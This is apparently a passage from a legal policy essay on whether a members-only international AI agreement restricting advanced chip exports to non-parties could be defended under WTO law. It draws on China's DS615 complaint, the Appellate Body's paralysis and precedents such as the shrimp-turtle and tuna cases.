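A members-only rule would apply to every non-party, but the strength of a security defence depends on which country is refused. Jaffe thinks the clause on military supplies would be the United States' best legal defence in a dispute with China. Reuters has reported that the Chinese military acquired Nvidia chips, and the panel in the Hong Kong case suggested that this clause does not require a grave emergency. Jaffe also cites a test by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, which considers how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive they are and whether there is military tension.

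Under Ikeda's test, suppliers could defend a ban on selling advanced chips to China, but would struggle to defend one on selling them to Brazil if Brazil's only fault were not signing the agreement. To apply the same rule to a neutral country, they would have to rely mainly on the general exceptions and show that the ban was necessary for safety.

### China's complaint about the American controls

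China requested talks with the United States at the WTO on 12 December 2022, two months after the first controls on AI chips. In the case, DS615, China alleges breaches of GATT Articles I and XI and of the agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. Its services claim is that the United States does not fairly administer its limits on what Americans may do for Chinese chipmakers.

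China complained that the United States controls about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under internationally recognised agreements and resolutions, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because China used treaty-based controls as a benchmark for criticising American ones, it would find it harder to argue that all such controls are illegitimate.

The United States agreed to talks and let Taiwan join them, but not Russia. China has since expanded its complaint several times but has not taken it to a panel. The US Trade Representative's page on the case, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending. In June 2026 China's commerce ministry was still urging the United States to stop "discriminatory measures", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial,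 supply* (2026).

The United States could not have prevented a panel for long, because a country can block only the first request for one. China may prefer to leave the law unsettled. A ruling that narrowed the security exception would also threaten China's own controls on gallium, germanium and, if its October draft takes effect, AI technology.

### Why a ruling might not bind the United States

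The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals of panel rulings, has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. A group of 132 governments proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, saying the body had created rights and obligations not in the agreements.

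A government that loses before a panel can appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, which leaves the ruling without binding force. The United States did this after a panel ruled in January 2026 against its clean energy tax credits, in a case China brought (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*). It could do the same with a ruling on chips.

The Netherlands and Japan are more exposed because Japan and the European Union take part with China in an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitration. A ruling against Dutch or Japanese controls on chipmaking machines could therefore become binding. If they did not comply, China could seek permission to restrict their trade in return. A small non-party could win the same ruling but gain little, because its own trade restrictions would hardly affect a large supplier.

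### Whether an agreed standard would help

Trager and colleagues argue that trade restrictions are easier to defend if they follow an internationally agreed standard, which their proposed organisation would write. It would be evidence that governments shared an objective and had considered the costs of pursuing it. They think effective controls based on such a standard would probably pass the necessity test. They also point to the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which encourages governments to base their product rules on international standards.

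An agreed standard would counter China's main accusation against the United States, that it uses security as a pretext to keep its technological lead. A rule written by many governments, including some without chip companies, would look less like protection for Nvidia than a list drawn up by the United States would.

The argument based on the technical barriers agreement is weaker. That agreement deals with the characteristics of products and how companies make them, so it suits a ban on importing unsafe AI products better than a refusal to sell chips to a whole country. An exclusive group might also be unable to rely on it. In a 2012 case about "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-protection agreement as a source of international standards because new countries could join only by invitation. An AI agreement whose members could veto applicants might be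 rejected as a source of standards for the same reason, whereas any state can join the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### A non-party that meets the standard

Suppose a country passes the licensing law that the AI agreement requires and lets the agreement's inspectors into its data centres, but does not sign because it dislikes the voting rules. If the suppliers relied on the general exceptions, they would probably have to allow sales to that country, because conditions there would be the same as in a member state.

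The nearest precedent is a United States ban on importing shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the United States applied the ban, partly because the ban excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when it was caught with American-approved methods. The United States then agreed to consider programmes that differed from its own but were comparably effective, and it won the next challenge in 2001.

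A second country might pass the same law but refuse inspectors. Suppliers could reasonably refuse to sell to it, because they could not check whether it was following the law. They could also ask any non-party to promise not to resell the chips, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for Schedule 3 exports.

The same logic applies to members that break the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members keep trading even if they have not passed the laws it requires. If an AI agreement did the same but refused chips to a non-party that had been inspected, its members could hardly claim that safety explained the difference. The simplest way to avoid this problem would be to exempt non-parties that comply, as the ozone treaty does.

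The security exception would give supplier countries more freedom to refuse even a compliant non-party, provided the refusal was plausibly connected to their security. In either case, WTO law binds only governments, so it would not oblige Nvidia to accept an order even if it required the United States to permit the sale.

### The chemical bans have apparently never faced a challenge

No government appears to have challenged the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade bans at the WTO. Jaffe found very few disputes over security-based export controls, and none of those he discusses concerns the convention. Rautenbach and Kumar discuss how the convention relates to WTO agreements and mention no dispute over the bans. They say the convention's aim of promoting free trade in chemicals is consistent with the GATT's purpose, but they do not say which exception would justify banning this trade with non-parties.

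Several governments could have complained to the WTO. Egypt and Israel are members, and Taiwan joined in 2002 as a separate customs territory. But the trade was small, and a complainant would have had to argue publicly for easier access to chemical weapons precursors. The absence of a case is therefore weak evidence that the bans are legal. A challenge to a chip ban would be much more likely, because the ban could cost a rich country outside the agreement billions of dollars and asking for chips doesn't carry the stigma of asking for precursors.

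### A lawful rule can still be unfair

In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the law student Shivam Kumar argues that countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle group had no international forum where they could contest their rank. They could in fact have complained to the WTO, as China did, but could not have counted on a binding result. Kumar wants public criteria for access, a role for affected countries in setting them, and a way to have decisions reviewed. He concedes that published criteria would still sort countries into groups, and that the most technologically advanced states would have the most influence over the criteria.

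WTO law would do little about that influence. The main test is whether there is a good reason for treating countries differently, not whether they had an equal say in the rules or can equally afford to follow them. Suppose an AI agreement required every state to run a regulator costing $20 million a year. Malawi would have a weak claim of discrimination because the United States would face the same condition, even though the cost would be trivial for the United States and heavy for Malawi.

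Letting Malawi meet a lower standard might be fairer, but it would treat trading partners unequally and need its own legal justification. It would also leave Malawi's data centres less closely supervised. Members could avoid both problems by paying for Malawi's regulator.
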